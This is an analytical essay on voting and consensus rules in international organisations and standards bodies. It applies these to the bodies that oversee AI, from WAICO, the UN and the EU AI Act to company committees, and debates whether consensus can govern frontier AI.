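*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003) models an organisation that has no court or police force to enforce its decisions. Its members face a long series of proposals, each of which benefits them all equally, but only if they all take part. If one country in a customs union refuses to raise the common tariff, for example, it may undo the effect for all. Taking part costs some members less than the benefit and others more, and members learn their own costs only when a proposal comes up. They vote, and then each decides whether to do what the vote requires. If anyone refuses, cooperation ends for good.

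Suppose a board has three members. Each proposal brings every member a benefit of 10, and each member's cost is either 5 or 15, with equal probability. A member with the low cost gains 5 if the board acts, and one with the high cost loses 5. Under unanimity the board acts only when all three have low costs, which happens one time in eight, so membership is worth an average of 0.625 per proposal to each member. Under majority rule the board also acts when two members are in favour and one is against, which doubles the average to 1.25.

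A member who has just lost a vote can save 5 by refusing to comply, but gives up 1.25 for every future proposal. Complying is therefore worthwhile only if the member expects at least four more proposals.

| Chance of another proposal after each one | Future proposals expected | Their value to each member under majority rule | Does an outvoted member obey? | Best workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
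| 50% | 1 | 1.25 | No | Unanimity |
| 75% | 3 | 3.75 | No | Unanimity |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | Just | Majority |
| 90% | 9 | 11.25 | Yes | Majority |

Maggi and Morelli use one number to represent how much members value the future. It is higher if governments are patient and stable, and if the organisation makes decisions often. If it is high enough, members comply with majority decisions even when they lose the vote. Otherwise, unanimity is the best rule that members will follow, because it never requires anyone to act against their own interest.

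In this model, requiring a supermajority makes compliance harder, even though it looks like a natural compromise for impatient members. Someone who loses under a nine-vote rule is just as tempted to refuse as someone who loses under a seven-vote rule, but has less reason to stay, because a board that needs more votes adopts fewer useful proposals. If the 12 members of the camera board had the same costs and benefits as the three members above, an outvoted member would need to expect about 9 more proposals to obey under a seven-vote rule, 12 under an eight-vote rule and 25 under a nine-vote rule.

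The winners of a vote can make it easier for the losers to comply by compensating them, though this works only if the winners also care enough about the future to do so. An organisation can also require unanimity on sensitive questions, where members gain most by refusing to comply, and decide technical ones by majority. The European Union does roughly this, with unanimity for foreign policy and majorities for most other matters. Majority rule is also easier to manage among members who usually agree, since each has more to gain from staying.

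Members who expect to keep losing are a problem here, as they are in Buchanan and Tullock's model. If the camera companies expect to lose nearly every vote about records, future votes are worth little to them, so even a company that cares about the long term has little reason to comply. They will stay only if the network is worth more to them than what they lose in the votes, or if the law requires them to.

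Maggi and Morelli also consider projects that can go ahead without everybody. If members are too impatient for majority rule to work, the best they can do is let those who voted yes proceed alone, provided there are enough of them. For example, the United Kingdom stayed out of the euro while other EU countries adopted it. Members who lose a vote can then stay in the organisation without joining the project.

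### Which organisations vote

Maggi and Morelli expect organisations that use unanimity to be smaller. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. About 45% use majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to Forethought's summary, and smaller organisations are more likely to require unanimity, as Maggi and Morelli expect. However, Buchanan and Tullock's model would also predict unanimity in small bodies, because agreement is easier to reach there. The data do not show whether founders chose unanimity because they feared disobedience.

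Maggi and Morelli also predict that an organisation may switch from unanimity to majority rule as it grows, but never the other way. They point to the EU and to ISO, which made the change in the 1970s. The GATT's move towards consensus fits this prediction poorly, as does the similar shift that Gould found across many organisations.

Formal rules can hide this shift. Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters but often decide by consensus. Governments that doubt whether the losers would obey may keep the voting rule but avoid using it. That would fit the model's logic better than its prediction. Gould's alternative explanation is that democratic governments like consensus because it lets them bargain out of public view.

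Before joining, states that expect to lose votes often negotiate a right to withdraw. Treaties that set up organisations with majority or weighted voting are more likely to include an exit clause than those that require unanimity. An exit clause can make voting acceptable to a weaker state, but it also makes it easier for that state to leave after losing a vote.

### The treaty vote in Dubai

In December 2012, delegates from 151 states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on international phone and data services. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, hosted the meeting. The ITU normally decides by consensus, and its secretary-general had said it would do so in Dubai (Ermert, 2012, *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*).

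The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover the internet. The United States and European countries wanted it left out, while many other governments wanted the ITU to have a larger role. As part of a deal, negotiators had moved the subject from the treaty to a separate resolution. In the early hours of 13 December, the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim, asked delegates to hold up their nameplates to show the "sense of the room" on that resolution. He saw a majority in favour and declared the resolution adopted.

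Later that morning he told the conference that this had not been a vote, according to the transcript in ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2012). The Dutch delegate replied that it had not been consensus either, since several delegations had opposed the resolution. New Zealand asked the conference to record that it had voted against.

Delegates still settled some questions by consensus that evening. The chair presented a compromise text and said that delegates had already agreed to more than 95% of it. He asked for objections to an Asia-Pacific amendment stating that the treaty did not cover the content of communications, and added it when nobody objected. African states withdrew a proposal on internet naming and addressing after Canada objected.

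The African group then proposed that the preamble recognise member states' right of access to international telecommunication services. The United States, Sweden, the United Kingdom and others objected that the new words would mix states' rights into a passage about human rights, which belong to people. Botswana answered that a state without access could not provide services to its citizens. The chair suggested putting the words in a separate paragraph, but Canada still objected, and the chair said he would leave the text as it was.

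Iran then moved to close the debate and vote. The access paragraph passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, and the chair declared the whole treaty adopted. According to the ITU's transcript of the session, the US delegation immediately said it could not sign, and the UK delegation followed. The next day, 89 of the 144 eligible states signed.

The vote alone probably did not drive most of the 55 away. Of those voting yes or no, 70% supported the paragraph, so it would also have passed under a two-thirds rule. The US complained about provisions on spam and internet governance, which were already in the package. The UK also objected mainly to other parts, though it said the new paragraph could open the way to internet issues. Ermert reported before the vote that the US and European countries were ready to refuse any treaty with implications for the internet. If the conference had insisted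 on consensus, it would probably have produced a treaty without the disputed provisions, or no treaty.

The earlier show of nameplates may have done more damage. *WCIT*, by the European digital rights group EDRi, reports that the way the chair adopted the internet resolution was one reason the resolution became a sticking point for the states that did not sign. They had expected consensus, but he adopted it by a method he would not describe as a vote.

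The 55 states that did not sign the new treaty stayed in the ITU under the 1988 rules, much as members do in Maggi and Morelli's model when the willing go ahead alone. Some may only have wanted more time, since the secretary-general said certain governments needed to consult at home. In ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, he argued that the signatories represented most of the world's people. But international phone and data services connect them with the countries that did not sign, so the treaty was worth less to them without the US, the EU and Japan.

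The split continued into 2022. That year ITU members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general by a large margin, but they were still arguing about whether to change the regulations, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*.

### What makes losers accept a result

In Maggi and Morelli's model, members comply only when it is in their interest. Political scientists also study losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a result as legitimate. In 1997 Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory compared voters in 11 European democracies. People who had backed the losing parties were less satisfied with democracy than people who had backed the winners, but the gap was smaller in countries whose institutions shared power more widely. This gives some support to the idea that losers mind less under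 rules closer to consensus, although the countries also differed in other ways.

Peter Esaiasson and colleagues ran many experiments and found that whether people accepted a decision depended mainly on whether they liked it. A fairer procedure also made people more likely to accept it, but the effect was much smaller.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether hearing from other people makes a defeat easier to accept. They asked 181 online participants to vote on three proposals about work, such as a US federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants could explore a chart of other people, placed according to how much an AI model expected them to support the proposal. Clicking on a figure opened a short life story, with recordings from an interview about that person's experiences. Afterwards every participant saw decisions that went against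 their stated views. Those who had used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate and showed more trust and understanding toward the other participants, but the chart did not consistently make people more willing to engage with one another.

The participants did not have to carry out the decisions or pay for them. A company that has to delete valuable records may refuse even if it agrees that the process was fair. The experiment is more relevant to members who must explain a defeat to the people they represent. New Zealand's delegate in Dubai asked the chair what had happened the night before, because the industry at home was watching and the delegation needed "a very clear story to tell them". A board can give its losing members that story by announcing the rule in advance and publishing the count and its answers to their objections. This takes little effort, though Esaiasson may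 be right that the effect is small.

### The browser makers' own HTML

In June 2004, about 60 people attended a W3C workshop on the future of web applications. W3C had spent years developing new formats to replace HTML, the language used to write web pages. The browser makers Opera and Mozilla wanted to extend HTML instead, so that new features would work alongside existing pages. They asked for a straw poll on whether W3C should do this work.

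The proposal's supporters lost a poll at the 2004 W3C workshop by 8 to 11, and then lost by 8 to 14 on a narrower version of the question. W3C (2004) described the polls as non-binding, but said that it did not intend to put any resources into the idea. Ian Hickson of Opera wrote that all the browser makers at the workshop had favoured some version of the proposal, but that the other members easily outnumbered them. He asked whether the browser makers should "do our own thing" in public and submit the result to a standards body later, according to W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*.

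That same month, employees of Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and continued the work on HTML there. By 2006 W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, had accepted that trying to move the whole web to the stricter new formats at once "didn't work" (quoted by O'Reilly). In March 2007 W3C started a new HTML group to work towards convergence with WHATWG, as Dan Connolly's (2007) *call for participation* announced.

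W3C and WHATWG took another 12 years to converge, and both published versions of HTML in the meantime. In 2019 they signed an agreement under which WHATWG maintains the standard. W3C stopped publishing its own version, saying that two competing texts were generally harmful. It can still raise problems, propose changes and decide whether to endorse periodic snapshots of WHATWG's text. The majority at the 2004 workshop won the poll, but control of the standard eventually passed to WHATWG, whose steering committee consists of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

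### Consensus loses members too

The browser makers split from W3C over HTML even though W3C works by consensus. The straw poll only showed that there was no consensus for their proposal, which would have failed under any ordinary decision rule with 11 people against it. Hickson said he was considering a separate group because W3C had no consensus to do what the browser makers wanted.

Consensus tends to drive away people who cannot accept the default. The browser makers thought the web needed a better HTML soon, but W3C's default was not to work on one. Supporters of the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty moved their texts out of consensus talks for the same reason. Members with less to gain from change have no reason to leave a body that cannot act without them. A board that looks only at whether these members have stayed may wrongly conclude that consensus keeps everybody in.

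How much a departure matters depends on what the member can do alone. The people who outvoted the browser makers could not make browsers support the new formats, but the browser makers could build their version of HTML into their own products. Apple later did the same with its limit on certificates. W3C would have lost less by upsetting the majority, which is an uncomfortable conclusion because it means giving way to whoever controls the technology.

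W3C could have avoided the choice by letting the eight supporters work on HTML under its own rules, without committing the other members to use the result. Maggi and Morelli recommend something similar for impatient members. The work would have stayed open to comments from the rest of W3C, but there would have been two rival approaches under one name. This method suits optional standards better than rules that only work if everyone follows them. If the camera board let willing companies adopt the 30-day limit, drivers would still leave records with the companies that refused.

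On the camera board, consensus keeps the companies in the network but may lead the community members to leave. The community members have no cameras to withdraw, but they can stop attending and ask the legislature for a 30-day limit instead. The companies could not veto such a law, so they also have a reason to let the board pass some limits they dislike.

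## The decision rules of bodies that oversee AI today

Governments, companies and experts mostly sit on separate bodies that oversee AI, and the public usually takes part by sending in comments. None of these bodies is quite like the camera board, where companies, governments and the public vote together.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, a ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38 (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, for the state news agency Xinhua, 2026). Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are members. The first 37 members include neither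 the United States nor any EU country, according to the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

Only states can join WAICO. Their representatives sit on a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Companies and individuals can give WAICO money if the Council approves.

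According to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras, Article 7 of the agreement requires at least two thirds of the members to attend and to try first to reach consensus. If they have made every effort and failed, two thirds of the members "present and voting" can decide. Magliveras calculates that with 29 members any 13 votes would be enough, but the right number is 14. Two thirds of 29 is 19.3, so at least 20 members must attend, and if all 20 vote, 13 yes votes are only 65%.

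| Members | Must attend | Yes votes needed if only that many attend and all of them vote | Yes votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The three-member row matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China became the first country to ratify in early November. Magliveras warns that with three members, one vote could be enough to pass a decision. With two members present, that could happen only if the other member abstained and WAICO left abstentions out of the count, as the UN does when it uses the same phrase. Under that rule, abstentions would lower the other figures too. If 6 of the 20 members at a meeting abstained, 10 yes votes would be enough.

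Once all 38 members have ratified, 18 of them could outvote the rest at a poorly attended meeting. A minority can easily prevent this by attending, since 13 members can block a proposal at a full meeting.

Formally, China has one vote like every other member, and the others could outvote it. But China proposed the organisation and hosts it, and SESEC points out that most of the other members have limited technology of their own. Steinberg's invisible weighting is therefore likely to operate here, whichever part of Article 7 the Council uses. Members' contributions will follow a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, but paying more does not bring more votes.

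WAICO's tasks are to train people, match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and coordinate members' rules and technical standards, all for civilian uses. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually issue binding principles. Any member that objected could leave on a year's notice.

### Votes at the United Nations

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. Most resolutions need a simple majority of those voting yes or no, while "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, so governments that vote for one do not have to follow it.

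The Assembly adopted its first broad resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024. The United States had led the drafting, and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Agreement has since become harder to find:

| Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of yes-or-no votes in favour |
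|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | | | |
| November 2025, autonomous weapons (committee) | 156 | 5 | 8 | 97% |
| February 2026, members of the scientific panel | 117 | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| November 2026, the UN's role in AI governance (committee) | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 | 58% |

The scientific panel has 40 experts, whom the Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints for three years. It will publish an annual assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly set it up in August 2025 together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting that first took place in July 2026. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. Magliveras complains that the UN's work on AI cannot lead to binding law, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

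The United States asked for a recorded vote on the members of the UN General Assembly's artificial intelligence panel, and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, according to the UN's account of the meeting. If the Assembly had needed consensus, the United States could have stopped the panel from starting work. Instead, the Assembly appointed the panel, though 72 of its 193 members didn't vote at all.

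The November 2026 vote was on a Russian draft that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored. Its title referred to support for the existing panel and Global Dialogue. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI and, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, while the United States and the EU objected. Russia's deputy UN ambassador accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions.

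Reports agree that the draft passed 79 to 57 but differ on the number of abstentions. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and attributes the figure to the UN. The difference doesn't affect the result because the committee's rule ignores abstentions. The draft would have failed if it had needed two-thirds of the votes for and against (91) or a majority of all participants, including those abstaining (at least 90).

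The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December. It could pass by a simple majority again, but the governments that voted no in committee include some with the most influence over the companies that develop AI. A narrow majority can establish the UN's position without changing what those governments do.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human instruction. Governments discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The members agreed in 2013 to take up the subject and in 2019 adopted 11 nonbinding guiding principles. In 2021 a conference of the treaty's members could not agree to negotiate new rules. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding what form it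 would take.

On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The experts have two years to produce a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will bind anyone, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) cites a Russian newspaper that described the decision as postponing the question until 2028.

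Supporters of stricter rules could easily win a vote outside the Geneva talks. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and only 5 voted against. But the resolution asked the talks to finish their work, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Unlike the backers of the Arms Trade Treaty, these supporters have so far used their majority only to press the consensus talks, not to replace them.

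The First Committee held recorded votes on 49 of the 63 texts it adopted in 2025, according to the UN, so reluctance to vote doesn't explain the difference. The likelier explanation is that a treaty would achieve much less without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on military AI in 2025, although the United States had supported a similar one the year before. The US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

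Consensus has kept both countries in the Geneva talks, but it also lets either one block the final text. A vote might have produced a treaty years ago, though probably without either of them. It is unclear how much of the 13 years was due to the rule, because governments also disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is and whether existing law already covers it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides oversight of AI among several bodies. The AI Board, which has one representative from each of the 27 member governments, mainly advises the European Commission and helps national regulators act consistently. It needs a two-thirds majority, or 18 votes, to adopt its rules of procedure. Companies, small businesses, universities and civil society groups sit on an advisory forum, the nearest the EU has to a multi-stakeholder board for AI. The forum can give opinions but cannot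 make decisions.

The European Commission has most of the power over the largest models. The EU AI Act lets it demand information from developers, fine them and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The 27 commissioners can decide by simple majority, though they usually reach decisions without a vote.

When the Commission wants to make detailed rules under the Act, it often has to consult a committee of the member governments. The committee approves a measure if at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population support it, and the same majority against can stop it. If neither side has enough votes, the Commission can usually go ahead, though not if, for example, a simple majority of the countries is opposed.

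The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN's. Its members can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or is powerful enough to face the Act's stricter requirements. The alert must give reasons, and the Commission can then decide whether to investigate. The panel cannot restrict a model, but neither companies nor governments can veto its alerts.

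The code of practice for general-purpose models was produced without a vote. It explains how developers can meet the Act's obligations on transparency, copyright and the most serious risks. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The chairs published three drafts, and the final text appeared in July 2025. They decided which comments to accept, much as an IETF chair would, but did not have to find rough consensus among the participants.

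Developers could refuse the code, because signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Refusing had milder consequences for Meta than leaving a treaty would have for a government, but the company still has to comply with the Act. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies, which gives companies a reason to take part even when they dislike the text.

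Two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the European technical standards for riskier uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, whose votes carry different weights. Groups that speak for consumers and workers can take part in the discussions but cannot vote.

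CEN and CENELEC missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for the AI standards. Normally, national bodies comment and vote on a draft, the committee revises it, and the national bodies vote again. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed the AI standards to skip the second vote if the first was positive. They also put a small group of experts in charge of finishing the most delayed drafts.

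The shortcut keeps the weighted vote but removes the chance to reject a revised text. That chance matters most to a national body that votes yes at first, expecting the committee to fix a problem. When ISO and IEC voted on Microsoft's file format, ten countries switched to yes between the ballots, which shows how much a second vote can change. A national body that knows there will be only one vote has more reason to vote no.

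### The protocol that connects AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a database. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to such software, and rivals including OpenAI and Google adopted it. Because all of these companies depend on MCP, it is the kind of shared technology Simcoe describes, and its users had reason to worry about one competitor controlling it.

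In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source projects. Block and OpenAI contributed projects too, and the founding members also included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. Representatives of member companies dominate the foundation's governing board, which decides on budgets, new members and new projects. Each project keeps control of its own technical direction, as the maintainers of Rust do.

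MCP's maintainers decide what goes into it. Under rules the project published in 2025, they take part as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer must sponsor it. Core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The lead maintainers, originally the two engineers who created the protocol at Anthropic, can veto any decision.

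A veto held by two people is further from consensus than anything at the IETF or W3C, but it avoids deadlock because somebody can always give a final answer. As with Rust, users' main protection is that they can copy the work and continue without its owners. That protection is strong for Google or Microsoft but weak for a small developer, who needs whichever version the large companies support.

### Inside the companies

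Meta set up its Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The members, who began work in 2020, include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. A five-member panel hears each case and tries to reach consensus, and decides by majority if it can't. A majority of the whole board must then approve the draft decision.

Meta has promised to obey its Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's broader recommendations. Those recommendations can still matter more than the decisions. In February 2024 the board agreed with Meta that a misleadingly edited video of President Biden could stay up, but called the company's policy on manipulated media incoherent. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-made content. In January 2025,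 however, Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme without waiting for the board's advice, and the board later criticised Meta for acting hastily.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews content and cannot stop the company from releasing an AI model. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, then made up of four OpenAI directors, the power to delay a release until the company has addressed the committee's safety concerns. OpenAI kept the committee when it restructured in October 2025, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's authority a condition of allowing the restructuring.

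Unless a company's own documents require more, Delaware law lets a majority of the committee members at a meeting decide. If all four members attended, three would have to vote to delay a model, and a 2–2 tie would leave the release on schedule. If a model instead needed the committee's approval before release, two members could block it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company indirectly, by choosing directors. Under the design that Anthropic published in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority, and elect their own successors. They do not approve models, so their influence depends on the directors they pick. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. The supermajority requirement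 protects the trustees unless the company's largest investors agree with one another.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed that a board's formal power can fail when the staff disagree. Four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, as they were entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, which could have stripped the company of its value, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A stricter decision rule might have prevented the vote, but no rule would have kept Altman out once the employees were ready to leave.

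### How the rules compare

| Body | Who decides | Rule | What it can impose | Community members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Governments | Consensus, then two thirds | Decisions on its own programmes; binding rules uncertain | No seats |
| UN General Assembly | Governments | Simple majority, or two thirds on important questions | Recommendations | No seats |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Governments | Consensus | A text that binds only states that accept it | Can observe |
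| European Commission | Commissioners | Simple majority, though votes are rare | Fines and withdrawal of models | Can advise |
| EU code of practice | Appointed chairs | Chairs' judgement | Commitments by companies that sign | Could comment |
| European AI standards | National standards bodies | Weighted vote | An easier way to comply with the law | Can comment |
| MCP | Individual maintainers | Vote, with a veto for lead maintainers | The text of the protocol | Can propose changes |
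| Meta's Oversight Board | Independent members | Consensus, then majority | Decisions on individual posts | Users can appeal |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Company directors | Majority, unless its own rules require more | Delay of a model | No seats |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees | Vote | Choice of directors | No seats |

Consensus is most common among governments, which can refuse to carry out a decision, and weakest where someone can act alone. The Commission and OpenAI's committee are the only bodies in the table that can directly keep a model from its users. Neither needs the agreement of the company's rivals, other governments or the public. The Commission's power comes from law and the committee's from ownership of the company, and their voting rules mainly determine how easily they can use that power.

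The bodies that consult the widest range of people tend to have the least authority. About 1,000 people could comment on the EU code, which companies can decline to sign, while four directors could delay a model from OpenAI. None of the bodies gives community members a vote on whether a company may release a frontier model. MCP comes closest to letting users take part in decisions, but the users who become maintainers are software developers, many of whom work for the companies that build AI. People whose employer replaces them with an agent, or whose records an agent reads, have no obvious way to participate.

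## Whether consensus can hold for oversight of frontier AI

No multi-stakeholder board can yet stop a company from releasing a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. A board with that power would probably start out deciding by consensus, since the countries and companies it most needs could refuse to join otherwise. Critics expect consensus to fail on such a board for four reasons. AI capabilities change within months. The few countries and companies that build frontier systems can block a decision or leave. Rivals cannot check each other's claims. And failing to act may be the board's most harmful mistake.

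### Months against years

The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* argues that a process like the UN's cyber security talks cannot keep pace with a technology whose capabilities shift every few months. Governments first convened an expert group for those talks in 2004, and it took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave. The next round deadlocked in 2017. Even the IETF, whose engineers can test their ideas, took more than two years on average to finish a standard in Simcoe's sample.

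The best reply is that a board can do its slow work in advance. It could spend two years agreeing on safety tests and on what happens to a model that fails them, then apply the rule in a day. Similarly, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal by If Anyone Builds It to halt work towards superintelligent AI, describes its numerical thresholds as guesses and suggests in its notes that such details might belong outside the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

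That works for dangers the board has foreseen, but if a new model can do something nobody thought to test for, the members have to make a new decision quickly. However, it is unclear how much of the delay over cyber security was due to consensus. After the deadlock, the UN General Assembly, which can vote, set up two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. By 2021 both had reaffirmed the same 11 norms.

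### The few who can block or leave

The United States and China have most of the world's advanced chips, computing power and AI capability, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Under consensus, either country could block any decision. In 2026 the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council. Twenty countries and the European Union then called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, and India did not either, according to The Indian Express.

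Supporters of consensus have a strong counterargument because no decision rule binds a developer that stays outside the regime. If a board votes 7 to 2 for a pause and the two countries opposed are home to the frontier companies, those companies can continue. Consensus would at least have kept both countries involved in the measures they could accept. Without weighted voting, the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join, according to Forethought. Even The Indian Express, which criticizes consensus as too slow, warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and invite a rival set of standards.

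So the power to leave counts against voting at least as much as against consensus, as Maggi and Morelli's model also suggests.

The case for consensus is weaker for companies than for countries. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* notes that the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review. But the company's own government could. If the United States and China each made a board's decisions binding on companies at home, a company that lost a vote would find it hard to move its staff and data centres elsewhere. Both governments would have to agree to this first, so the board would still depend on countries' consent.

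Keeping every major developer on a board also has a drawback. If the board never stops anything, it may reassure the public without protecting it, and legislatures may put off passing laws because the board already exists.

### Claims that nobody can check

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual limits on military capabilities. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic, arguing that the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

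An invented example shows how distrust prevents agreement. Suppose a joint pause is worth 10 to each of two rival countries, but a country that pauses while the other secretly continues loses 30. Agreeing makes sense only for a country that is more than 75% sure the other will pause. At 60% it expects to lose 6 by agreeing, and at 80% it expects to gain 2. Under consensus both countries must be that sure before a pause can be agreed, and a country that wants to avoid one can always say it needs more proof.

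Inspection could raise their confidence. War on the Rocks compares a data centre with a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and places frontier computing between technologies that are easy to inspect and those that are hard. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is at least a large physical object. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the obstacle is a lack of inspectors and access, which a board could fix. If verification is impossible, a majority vote to pause will fail too, because the members who voted for it will suspect one another.

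### When doing nothing is the worst mistake

Where companies may release a model unless the board stops them, requiring consensus makes release more likely, which seems wrong if the model could cause irreversible harm. This is the critics' strongest point, but it doesn't apply where companies need the board's approval first, because there consensus favours caution. Blocking a safe model can also do harm, such as delaying a medical discovery or giving a lead to a rival that ignores the board.

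Chatham House expects that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, when inaction has become too harmful. It therefore recommends preparing draft treaties, expert networks and diplomatic back-channels now. This advice is sensible, and it makes consensus look more workable, since people who could not agree beforehand may agree within weeks of a disaster. But relying on a crisis to bring agreement means accepting the first disaster, which could be large.

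### Baruch and the veto

Governments faced all four problems in 1946. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and license the rest. Once the controls were working, countries would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those they had.

Baruch also wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their vetoes over punishing violators, though only on atomic energy, because he thought punishment had to be quick. "To delay may be to die," he said in the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would also have simplified inspection by letting only the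 authority lawfully do dangerous work. Inspectors could then treat anyone else doing it as a warning, without having to judge their intentions.

The veto was awkward for the United States, which had strongly supported it when governments wrote the UN Charter because Washington would not let the Security Council order American forces into action without its consent. Wu (1972) describes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, how the officials and scientists who had drafted the technical scheme unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties. They thought a control system could at most provide a warning. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

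The commission could vote, and on 30 December 1946 it approved a report containing Baruch's main ideas by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946) records the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko's objections that the veto proposals amounted to revising the UN Charter and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. In November 1948 the General Assembly backed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6.

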